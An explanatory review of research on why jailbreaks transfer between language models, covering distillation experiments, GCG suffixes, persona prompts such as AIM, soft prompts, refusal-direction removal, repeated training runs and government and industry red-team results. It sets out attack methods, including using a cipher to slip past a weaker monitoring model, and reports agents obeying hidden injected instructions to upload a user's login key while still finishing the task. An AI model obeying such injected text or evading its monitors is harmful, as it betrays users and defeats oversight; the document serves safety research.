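Angell and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026 under the title *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. This version also includes a comparison of different kinds of jailbreak, which they describe as qualitative. Persona-style jailbreaks, which use ordinary language to give the model a role or a reason to help, transferred far more often than ciphers. The researchers suggest that natural language exploits features that models' representations share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

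The jailbreak survey by Xu and colleagues fits this pattern. Of its 13 methods, CipherChat kept the smallest share of its success on new models, and the persuasion method PAP kept the largest.

A simpler possible explanation for both results is that models differ in how well they read ciphers. In his talk, Angell showed a request for remote-access malware with all the vowels removed. The model misread it and gave harmless advice on logging in to another computer. A cipher that works on one model can fail on another because the second model didn't understand the request. This would look like a model-specific weakness even if the two models' refusals were equally easy to get around.

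### Making two models more alike

A correlation between similarity and transfer doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). They then tested whether jailbreaks that work on the student became more effective against the teacher, which was the attacker's target.

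The teacher answered 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the student trained on those answers for a single pass. Because this kind of training tends to weaken a model's refusals, the researchers mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student had written before training, ten for each of 512 harmful requests. They never sent the teacher a harmful request or a jailbreak, so anything the student learned about the teacher's weak points had to come from the teacher's answers to harmless instructions.

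Distilling one model into another from a different family made the two more similar in three pairs of models. Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. Distilling Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 3B, raised similarity by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family hardly changed similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as alike as their sizes allow.

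Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs, whether the researchers counted only the strongest jailbreaks or included weaker ones. To build new attacks on the students, they first disabled a student's refusals so that it would write a harmful answer. They then used GCG, the gradient method described in the last section, to find a string of tokens that made the same student, with its refusals intact, likely to give that answer. Strings built on the distilled students jailbroke the teachers more often than strings built on the original students. According to Angell, the success rate rose marginally for the smallest models, by close to half for the next pair and by even more for the biggest.

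This is causal evidence because the researchers altered only the student. The teacher's own weakness cannot explain the increase, since the teacher stayed the same. The wording of the jailbreaks on the fixed list also stayed the same.

The exact cause of the increase is less clear, because distillation changes a model in many ways at once. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer kept rising. If the measured similarity were the whole cause, transfer should have levelled off too. Angell and colleagues measured similarity at one layer, and they suggest that the curves differ because transfer depends on the whole model.

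One of the students, Qwen2.5 7B, also became safer against one jailbreak, which complicates the result. The AIM jailbreak, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli, had worked very well on Qwen, with an average strength of almost 0.9, and poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After learning from Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse AIM prompts too.

A change like this can raise the transfer rate without giving the models a new shared weakness. Before distillation, the AIM prompts were strong jailbreaks for the student but mostly failed on the teacher, which lowered the rate. Once the student resists them, they no longer count toward the rate, and a larger share of the remaining strong jailbreaks also works on the teacher. The two models' vulnerability profiles become more alike because the student has lost a weakness that the teacher mostly lacked.

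When a listener asked whether the added safety came from the teacher or was a side effect of further training, Angell said he did not think the evidence could separate the two. Training a student on a third model's answers would help separate them. If that student's jailbreaks became equally good at breaking the original teacher, the cause would be the extra training, not the student's growing resemblance to the teacher. The sample is also small, with three pairs of models and one training setup for each.

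### Attacks on words and attacks on vectors

The attacks discussed so far are written as text, which can be sent to any model. An attacker with a copy of a model can also alter its internal vectors directly. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) call the first kind data-space attacks and the second representation-space attacks. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but representation-space attacks do not unless the two models' vectors are aligned.

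The proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently. For example, suppose network A represents an input as the pair (2, 5) and outputs the first number, 2. Network B stores the same pair in reverse, as (5, 2), and outputs the second number, which is also 2.

If an attacker changes the input so that A's representation becomes (−1, 5), B's becomes (5, −1) and both networks output −1, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead leaves the input alone and subtracts 3 from the first stored number in each network, A holds (−1, 5) and outputs −1. B holds (2, 2) and still outputs 2, because B's output doesn't depend on its first number.

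Suppose model A computes *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its representation of the input *x* and *w* is the set of weights that turns the representation into an output. Model B's representation is A's transformed by an invertible matrix, with the weights adjusted to give the same output. Let *Q* be the matrix that converts B's representation back into A's. Adding a vector δ to A's representation changes A's output by *w* · δ, while adding δ to B's representation changes B's output by *w* · *Q*δ. These changes are equal for every δ only if *Q* leaves the weights *w* unchanged, which an arbitrary matrix will almost never do.

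If *Q* is a random rotation, the attack barely transfers. Half the time it pushes B in the wrong direction, and the average size of its effect on B is only about √(2/(π*H*)) times its effect on A, where *H* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the proof illustrates why such attacks might fail but is little evidence of how often they do.

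They then looked for the same contrast in trained models. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random seed. Attacks on the pictures worked on new networks about as well as on the ones they were tuned against, or slightly less well. Attacks on the networks' internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though attacks on the first layer sometimes worked, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much at that point. Making the attack larger increased its success on the source network without helping it transfer.

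For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed in front of the user's request. The vectors need not match any words, so nobody could type them into a chat window. The researchers tuned soft prompts of 80 vectors against one model and inserted them into others with vectors of the same length. The soft prompts rarely made the other models more harmful. But the tuning was unstable even on the source model, where some soft prompts worked much better than others, and the researchers say this limits what they can conclude.

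Another experiment used 13 closely related models, made by saving one Llama model before fine-tuning and at four points during fine-tuning on each of three datasets. Soft prompts transferred easily between these models, often with no loss of success. The related models' vectors pointed in nearly the same direction for the same text, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05.

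Gupta and colleagues also used CKA, a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the vectors and ignores rotation. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99, so two models can arrange texts almost identically while using quite different coordinates. The neighbour measure that Angell and colleagues used also ignores rotation. A text jailbreak may need only a similar arrangement, because each model converts the words into its own coordinates. A soft prompt skips that conversion, so it needs the coordinates themselves to match.

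### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

Many models accept images as well as text. Attackers can tune the pixels of an image until one of these vision-language models complies with a harmful request. In 2024, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reported that such images worked on the models they were tuned on but almost never on others, even when the models shared a vision component or a language model. This was puzzling because photographs altered to fool one image classifier often fool others easily.

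Gupta and colleagues argue that image attacks fail to carry over between models because of how the models take in images. In the designs they studied, a vision encoder converts the picture into vectors, and a projector converts those into vectors the language model can use. Each model learns its own projector, so an altered image acts on a language model much like a soft prompt, adding vectors that are meaningful only to that model.

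To check this, they searched for text jailbreaks on 16 such models, without an image. They tuned a string of tokens against two models at a time and tested it on the other 14. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0 to 100% across its targets, and tended to be higher on models built around the same language model as the source. Sharing a vision component made little or no difference. General resistance in these models therefore doesn't explain why image jailbreaks fail.

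The researchers also compared the models' vectors for ordinary pictures. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer, models built around the same language model had similar vectors again. When the researchers bypassed the vision encoder and projector and tuned the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer. This suggests that the projector blocks transfer.

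The two partial exceptions in the 2024 study fit the same explanation. Image jailbreaks transferred somewhat between saved versions of a single model, and between models that had the same starting weights and differed only slightly in their image training data. In both cases, one would expect the projectors to match.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, suggests that mismatched internal connections of this kind are a natural defence against transfer, but they offer no protection against an attacker who has a copy of the target model. The experiments covered only models with a separate projector, and Gupta and colleagues note that representations may become more alike as models grow, which would weaken the defence.

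Text attacks do not always transfer either. The same GCG strings from the last section worked far less often on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on Qwen3-4B. GCG uses one model's gradients to choose each token, so it may find strings whose effect depends on that model's particular vectors. Readable prompts tuned on a Qwen model worked much better on other model families, as one would expect if models are most alike in how they represent ordinary meaning.

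### Common directions inside a model

Studies of what jailbreaks do inside a single model suggest what different models might have in common. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in several open models depends largely on one direction in each model's activations. Removing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

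*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) used this refusal direction to examine about 10,000 machine-optimised suffixes, strings added to the end of a request. Requests whose activations were initially less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak, and suffixes for them transferred more. The suffixes that transferred also tended to push activations away from the refusal direction and to shift them at right angles to it. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted transfer only weakly.

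The finding about requests supports the idea of a shared strength. Some requests are close to the point where a model starts refusing, and if that point is similar across models, those requests will be easy to jailbreak on all of them. The sideways shifts are harder to interpret. They show that a transferable suffix does more than suppress refusal. A sideways shift can also go in far more directions, so models have more room to differ.

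Different jailbreaks can also have similar effects inside a model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) derived a vector from the activations that one class of jailbreak produces and used it to make other classes less effective, even those with little wording in common with the first. The paper also found that effective jailbreaks weakened the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. If several kinds of jailbreak work by weakening this signal, and other models have a similar one, that would explain why attacks with such different wording transfer.

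The evidence for a single mechanism is mixed, though. Simple classifiers can predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed, but only reliably for the kinds of attack they were trained on. Angell also doubts that one mechanism explains every attack. He finds it plausible that GCG strings exploit superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and can interfere with each other. A nonsense string could then disturb the refusal direction because of an accidental overlap. But he is not convinced that superposition explains persona jailbreaks, the most successful kind in his experiments.

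### Predicting the weak points of a new model

If similar models share weak points, tests on known models should help predict how a new one will fail. This is easiest when the new model is a version of a known one. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not used to train the predictor.

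Outsiders can't see the activations of closed models such as Claude and GPT, so they have to judge similarity from behaviour. One way is to send every model the same questions, convert the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and treat models with similar answers as neighbours. They can then estimate a new model's jailbreak success rate partly from the known rates of its neighbours.

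Helm and colleagues tried something similar in their study of 79 models. Adding behavioural similarity and the new model's raw score to the Rasch model reduced the average error by only about a seventh. The two were added together, so similarity alone may have contributed less. Most of the predictive power came from testing the new model on a few actual jailbreaks. With a remaining error of about 11 percentage points, the predictions can separate a weak model from a strong one, but they are far too imprecise to rank the most resistant models in the Arena, whose attack success rates were all within a few points of one another.

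## Do two training runs on the same data break on the same prompts?

Chang and colleagues tested whether two models with the same design and the same training data break on nearly the same jailbreaks, as they should if models share weak points because they learn similar things from similar data. They found that such models share many weak points, but hardly more than models trained on different data do.

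The experiment started from DataDecide, a public collection of small language models from the research institute Ai2. The collection covers 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and filtering pretraining text. For each recipe, Ai2 pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model three times, on 100 billion tokens each time. The three runs differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text.

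Chang and colleagues then post-trained each of the 75 resulting base models in two separate runs, producing 150 models. The two runs differed only in the order of the examples. Each run first trained the model to imitate good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and then to prefer the better of two answers. Each of the 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The prompts came from two public collections, WildJailbreak and HarmBench. Another model, WildGuard, classified which of the about 9.6 million responses were refusals.

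### Three kinds of pair

Any two of the 150 models share a pretraining run, only a data recipe, or neither. Chang and colleagues call models from the same run "MZ twins", after identical twins. The table shows how closely the profiles agree in each of the three cases, after Spearman's correction for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Number of pairs | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
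| One pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966–0.994 |
| The same data, in separate runs | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716–0.857 |
| Neither run nor data | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456–0.863 |

Using a separate training run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowers it by only another 0.032. The three averages fell in the same order in all 25 recipes. Even the least similar twins agreed more than the most similar models from separate runs. The result surprised the researchers, who had preregistered a prediction that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

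Unusual data can still make a large difference. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Models from separate runs of this recipe correlated at 0.794 with each other, but at only 0.647 with models from other recipes.

### How much separate runs share

A correlation of 0.811 means one run's profile accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in another's. For two runs on the same data, only about seven of the 3,211 prompts in this comparison broke one model at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. The 10% of prompts that broke one model most often broke a model from another run 93% as often as they broke the first.

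The differences are still large enough to matter to an attacker who wants a dependable jailbreak. A prompt that broke one model at least 90% of the time did the same to its twin in 75.0% of cases, to a model from another run on the same data in 60.9%, and to a model trained on different data in 58.7%. Only about 0.4% of prompts reached that 90% rate on all 150 models.

Runs agree partly because a few jailbreak templates work nearly everywhere and models nearly always refuse certain requests. For the HarmBench prompts built from 91 templates, Chang and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting template strength and request difficulty, as the first section described.

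The remainders correlated at 0.946 for twins, 0.421 for separate runs on the same data and 0.365 for different data. A single shared strength therefore doesn't fully explain how these models break. If it did, separate runs would have agreed about as well as twins. But 0.421 is well above zero, so some pairings of template and request work unusually well or badly on more than one run.

### Attack rankings and fingerprints

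The most successful of the 91 attack templates on one model was also the most successful on its twin in 67% of pairs. Between separate training runs on the same data, the top template matched in only 27% of pairs. That is far above the roughly 1% expected by chance, but it means that the best attack on one run poorly predicts the best attack on another.

The top templates are often close, since even twins disagreed a third of the time about which ranked first. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on its twin only 2.2% of the time, but on a separate run of the same data it reversed 25.3% of the time. For leads of more than 20 points, the rates were 0.05% for twins and 8.9% for separate runs. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, but the samples were just as small for twins, so sample size doesn't explain the difference.

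A profile can also identify the run it came from. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs, looked for the closest profile among the other 75 models, and found the model's twin from the same run all 75 times. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, the match was right 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of a held-out run was much harder. They got 24 of 50 models right, where guessing would get two.

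### Why the rate and the profile have different causes

The data recipe matters much more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' overall break rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed.

The two findings are compatible because a uniform shift doesn't change a correlation. If one recipe makes a model 5 percentage points easier to break on every prompt, its average rate rises by 5 points, but the correlation between its per-prompt rates and those of other models stays the same. A new pretraining run could instead make some prompts work better and others worse. Many of those changes would cancel out in the average but still lower the correlation.

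The 49% estimate is much less certain than the finding about profiles. Its 95% interval runs from 12% to 70%, and it depends on the judge. With another judge, Qwen3Guard, the data recipe accounted for 23% of the variance and the pretraining run for 49%. But the profile correlations barely changed, at 0.987 for twins, 0.842 for separate runs and 0.815 for different data.

One model per recipe is also too few to compare recipes' rates. The recipes' average rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model typically differed from its recipe's average by about as much. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

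### The same seed twice

Two runs with different seeds start from different weights and read the text in a different order. To test whether either difference explains why the runs have different weak points, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models from scratch twice more with its original seed. Each run took about four days on eight GPUs.

The reruns started from the same weights and used the same data order as the original, but they did not reproduce its weak points. The average correlation between the three runs' profiles was 0.844. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between twins.

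The runs diverge because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding makes the results differ very slightly. In a separate test, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed by a few parts in a million after one training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full run, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's weights and those of a run with a different seed.

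One further run shared only its starting weights with an earlier run, and another shared only the data order. Neither change made the profiles more alike, with a correlation of 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for runs that shared neither. The slightly higher correlation between same-seed runs may not mean much, since it comes from copies of one model. On harmless prompts, which test for unnecessary refusals, same-seed runs agreed less than runs with different seeds.

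If larger models behave the same way, a new version of a model built on the old base model would keep most of the old weak points, as long as its safety training stayed the same. A version pretrained from scratch would lose some of them and gain others, even if the developer changed nothing else.

### What differs inside the models

Twins have nearly the same refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.947. Models from separate runs have refusal directions that are nearly perpendicular, as one would expect if each run develops its own internal coordinates.

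Chang and colleagues then rotated one run's activations to line up with another's. After the rotation, removing the first run's refusal direction from the second model usually disabled its refusals too. In 11 of 12 models, this had at least half the effect of removing the model's own direction. Separate runs seem to refuse in similar ways, even though they refuse different prompts.

Another experiment tested whether the strength of this internal signal explains the different profiles. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far one model's activations pointed along its refusal direction. They then gave a model from another run the matching value along its own refusal direction while it wrote its answer. This raised the correlation between the two models about halfway to the level of twins. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the profiles less alike, so the increase depended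 on matching each value to its prompt. About half of the difference between runs seems to come from how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, and the other half remains unexplained. The experiment covered 12 pairings of models from a single data recipe.

### Late pretraining data

Even a small part of pretraining can change how a model responds to later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) copied one partly trained 1-billion-parameter model into six branches. Each branch trained on a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens, about 1% of its pretraining so far. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

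After identical instruction training, these two branches refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Identical preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch. Safety text helped only when it came last, and the effect almost disappeared when the final window made up a few hundredths of a percent of pretraining, so 500 million tokens would probably do little at the end of a run of several trillion.

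Lu and colleagues measured refusal rates on plain harmful requests, so their results are not direct evidence of which jailbreaks would work. But they found that two base models can look equally safe after one stage of training but not after the next. Such hidden differences may explain why models from separate pretraining runs have different weak points after the same post-training.

### Chance in later training and in sampling

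The order of examples in later training is also partly random. In the 150 models, it hardly changed which prompts worked, but it did affect the overall success rate. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on the rate when they trained small Llama and Mistral models further on harmless instructions. They repeated each training run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that spread may be sampling noise, because repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores.

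Chance also affects each answer a model writes. In Larsen's tests of plain harmful requests, 5% to 12% of the requests received more than one verdict across five seeds at temperature 0, even though a model at that setting always picks the most likely next token. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% did. The variation at temperature 0 probably comes partly from the same GPU rounding that makes training runs differ. Some of it comes from the judge's inconsistency, which alone explained at least 9 of the 81 changed verdicts for Qwen 2.5 7B.

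Verdicts tended to be more consistent for requests with openly alarming words such as "bomb" and less consistent for requests several sentences long. Jailbreaks often hide a request in a long story, so their results may vary more than those of plain requests, but Larsen did not test jailbreaks.

Chang and colleagues used the 150 models to estimate how much each of these sources of chance adds to the difference between one model's measured profile and the typical profile for its data recipe. With 20 responses per prompt, the pretraining run contributed about 67%, sampling 27% and the post-training seed 6%. With only one response per prompt, sampling noise would be 20 times as large, or about eight times the contribution of the pretraining run. Collecting more responses from one model reduces only the sampling noise and does not show how another run would behave.

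### How far the result reaches

In the audit of WildGuard's labels, humans confirmed only 53% of the responses it had called compliant, though it missed very few real successes. Such errors could inflate the agreement between twins, because twins write nearly identical responses and WildGuard may make the same mistake on both. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand, and twins still agreed more on these labels. The correlation was 0.635 for twins and 0.479 for separate runs, before any correction for noise. The difference of 0.156 is imprecise because the sample covered only four models and 100 prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

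The correlation between twins exceeded the correlation between separate runs by 0.204 in models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. All of these models are small, so the results don't establish whether the difference would shrink in much larger ones. Testing that would require several complete pretraining runs of a large model, and in earlier work a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

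The 150 models also share one basic design and one post-training method, so they are probably more alike than models from competing developers. Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, which was pretrained separately but post-trained in nearly the same way, had an average correlation with them of only 0.636. The 0.779 correlation for models trained on different data therefore probably overstates how much unrelated models have in common.

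The most serious limit concerns safety training. Chang and colleagues post-trained three of the base models again, replacing the examples that teach refusal with others from different public sources. The new models showed the same pattern as before, with correlations of 0.966 for twins and 0.788 for separate runs. But two models from the same pretraining run with different safety examples had a correlation of only 0.558. Changing the safety examples therefore altered the profile more than repeating pretraining did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they limit their claim about pretraining runs to models with the same safety training.

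Nearly all of this drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation between models from the same run fell to 0.390. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks it was 0.821, still higher than the 0.773 for separate runs with the same safety examples. The original safety examples included WildJailbreak training prompts, but the replacements did not. Safety examples probably mainly change how a model responds to attacks that resemble them, with the pretraining run having more influence on how it responds to other attacks.

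## How much of the difference comes from developers' safety work?

Chang and colleagues could change one factor at a time because their models were otherwise alike. Commercial models differ in many ways at once, so a gap in attack success rates between Claude and Gemini could have many causes besides chance differences between training runs. One is general capability, meaning how well a model understands and carries out tasks of any kind. The others are the developer's choices about post-training, what the model should refuse, whether it reasons before it answers, and the safeguards and software around it.

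Each of these could also change which attacks work. A more capable model may recognise that an email contains instructions meant to control it, but it can also read ciphers that a weaker model can't, and it is better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Post-training probably helps most against attacks that resemble its examples. The developer's policy determines what counts as a jailbreak. If one developer allows violent fiction and another forbids it, a trick for getting violent fiction is a jailbreak only on the second developer's model. Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect a trick, but attackers can imitate that reasoning with a fake chain of thought. A filter stops what its makers trained it to recognise. Agent software controls what the model sees and what it can do.

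### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested commercial models since 2023, often in partnership with their developers. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests to one system. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they found one in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

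AISI used requests for help with biological misuse to compare two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system and more than seven hours to break the newer one, about 40 times as long.

The 10-minute result depended on one public attack that still worked on the older system, while the newer system required a new attack. If the older system's developer had blocked the public attack, finding another might have taken hours. The time to a universal jailbreak depends on the easiest attack the testers found, and doesn't show how many others exist or how often they work. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk on the same work, AISI's Xander Davies called it "a pretty rough metric".

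Davies also compared different requests to a single model. Jailbreaking it took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This is the best evidence in UK AISI's work for the effect of developers' safety efforts, because the model's general capability and pretraining were the same for both. Davies attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse. For example, some monitoring models check for only one category of request. The kind of request may also matter, since AISI notes that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without making the model less useful.

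The time needed to break recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the developer. Models with downloadable weights were much easier to break than well-defended closed ones. An attacker with the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitor, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this was effective for open models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

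AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into them. Its testers have worked with several developers and have seen some of this effort firsthand. But AISI gives no figures for effort, so we can't tell from its data how much of the difference between systems comes from effort.

### Tests of 2026 models

AISI has continued to break newer systems. In spring 2026, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including those in multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the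 next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The research group FAR.AI got a different result for the same generation of models. It combined publicly known jailbreaks and a few of its own into about 1,500 attacks and ran them on four flagship models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. FAR.AI did find universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of about $58 for one model and $278 for the other.

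AISI's experts could break GPT-5.6 while FAR.AI's attacks could not, probably because the experts adjusted their attacks after each refusal. FAR.AI deliberately left out such adaptive attacks, as its head, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The FAR.AI ranking therefore mainly shows which developers have dealt with known techniques. A developer's rank depends heavily on its safety work, but a developer could move up the ranking without making its model much harder for an expert to break.

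### Does capability explain the gap?

More capable models were slightly harder to break in two contests, but capability seems to explain only a small part of the difference, which leaves room for safety work to matter. AISI compared models' robustness in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest with their scores on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success rates, which also corresponds to about 10% of the variation.

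The Arena's result has a p-value of 0.3, meaning that a sample of 13 models would show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time even if capability and robustness were unrelated. But the sample is too small to rule out a substantial relation. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, and if the true correlation were −0.5, a test on 13 models would fail to detect it more than half the time. Several of the models come from the same developer, which leaves even less independent evidence. The exam scores came from other organisations' tests, while the Arena ran most models with reasoning switched off.

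Comparing models of similar capability is another way to test the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The comparison is imperfect because Kimi doesn't accept images, so it couldn't attempt the tasks that involved operating a computer through screenshots. Gemini's rate was 16.2% on those tasks and 8.9% on tasks that used ordinary software tools.

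The gap is wider in more recent data. F5 Labs (2026), part of a security vendor, reported in July that the latest flagship models averaged between 38% and 53% on its capability measures, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the models are roughly similar in capability, capability can't explain much of the difference in their security scores.

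Within a family, capability and robustness seem to go together more closely. In the Arena, the three Claude models ranked in the same order for robustness as for capability, which would happen by chance one time in six. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. When the organisers reran their collection of successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a newer model usually has newer safety training as well as more capability, so the Amazon and Google comparisons can't separate their effects. The three Claude models belong to the same generation, but Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two ran without it.

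The pattern within families also has exceptions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents by hiding instructions in places such as comments in program files. An instruction might tell the agent to upload the user's private login key. The attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% against the much more capable GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often carried out the hidden instruction as a legitimate step in the job. It also completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so the user might see nothing wrong.

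In INFUSE, the correlation across models between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, another exam, was −0.28. This is close to the Arena's figure, though INFUSE used different attacks and mostly different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short.

### Training the model or adding classifiers

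When a commercial system blocks an attack, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate classifier stopped it. Two OpenAI documents from September 2026 help distinguish the two cases. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against cyber misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, and later detection of abuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly strengthened the classifiers, adding some that read the model's internal activations. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals.

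On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share not refused fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits new training techniques for the improved jailbreak resistance and reports that Astra is also much more robust to prompt injection.

GPT-5.6 Sol on its own let through two-fifths of OpenAI's test jailbreaks, but none of FAR.AI's attacks broke the complete system. Although the two tests used different attacks, the contrast suggests that GPT-5.6's classifiers provided much of its protection.

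It is harder to say how much of Astra's improvement comes from the new training, because Astra is a different and more capable model, and OpenAI also changed its pretraining data to improve its alignment. OpenAI also chose the tests. If they resemble the attacks used in training, the gain on unfamiliar attacks could be smaller.

A cleaner comparison would run the same attacks on one model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic has such a pair: AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers to trusted organisations, as Claude Fable 5 without safeguards. If an attack broke Mythos but not Fable, the safeguards would be what stopped it. The newsletter also reports that the US government restricted Fable on June 12, 2026, over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on June 30 after the problem had been dealt with. Eighteen days is very little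 time to train a new flagship model from scratch, so the fix was probably a change to the safeguards or some further training. The attacks that work on a model can therefore change within weeks, even if its name stays the same.

Classifiers can also create weak points that the model alone would not have. If a capable model understands a rare language or a cipher but the smaller model monitoring it does not, an attacker can hold the whole conversation in that language or cipher, and the monitor will miss the attack. AISI gives this as one way a more capable system could be easier to attack.

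### Different rules on what to refuse

A higher refusal rate may also reflect a stricter policy. GPT-6 Astra, for example, follows a stricter policy for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk and refuses a wider range of cyber requests from them. The same prompt could therefore work from one account and fail from another, so the results of a vulnerability test would depend on whether the tester's account was flagged.

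Testing only requests that every developer forbids reduces the effect of policy. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index limited to harms that are almost universally condemned. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement. Each model also receives harmless requests on the subjects the index covers, so a model can't reach the top by refusing everything.

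But the index reflects more than training. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any protections those services include, and runs open models without safety classifiers. This reasonably represents what a determined attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. However, an open model could score lower than a closed one even if both had the same safety training.

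### Reasoning before answering

Developers can teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers, a technique that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. AISI lists this among the measures that preceded the recent improvement in some systems. Because companies introduced it alongside new classifiers and faster fixes for known jailbreaks, AISI's tests can't isolate its effect.

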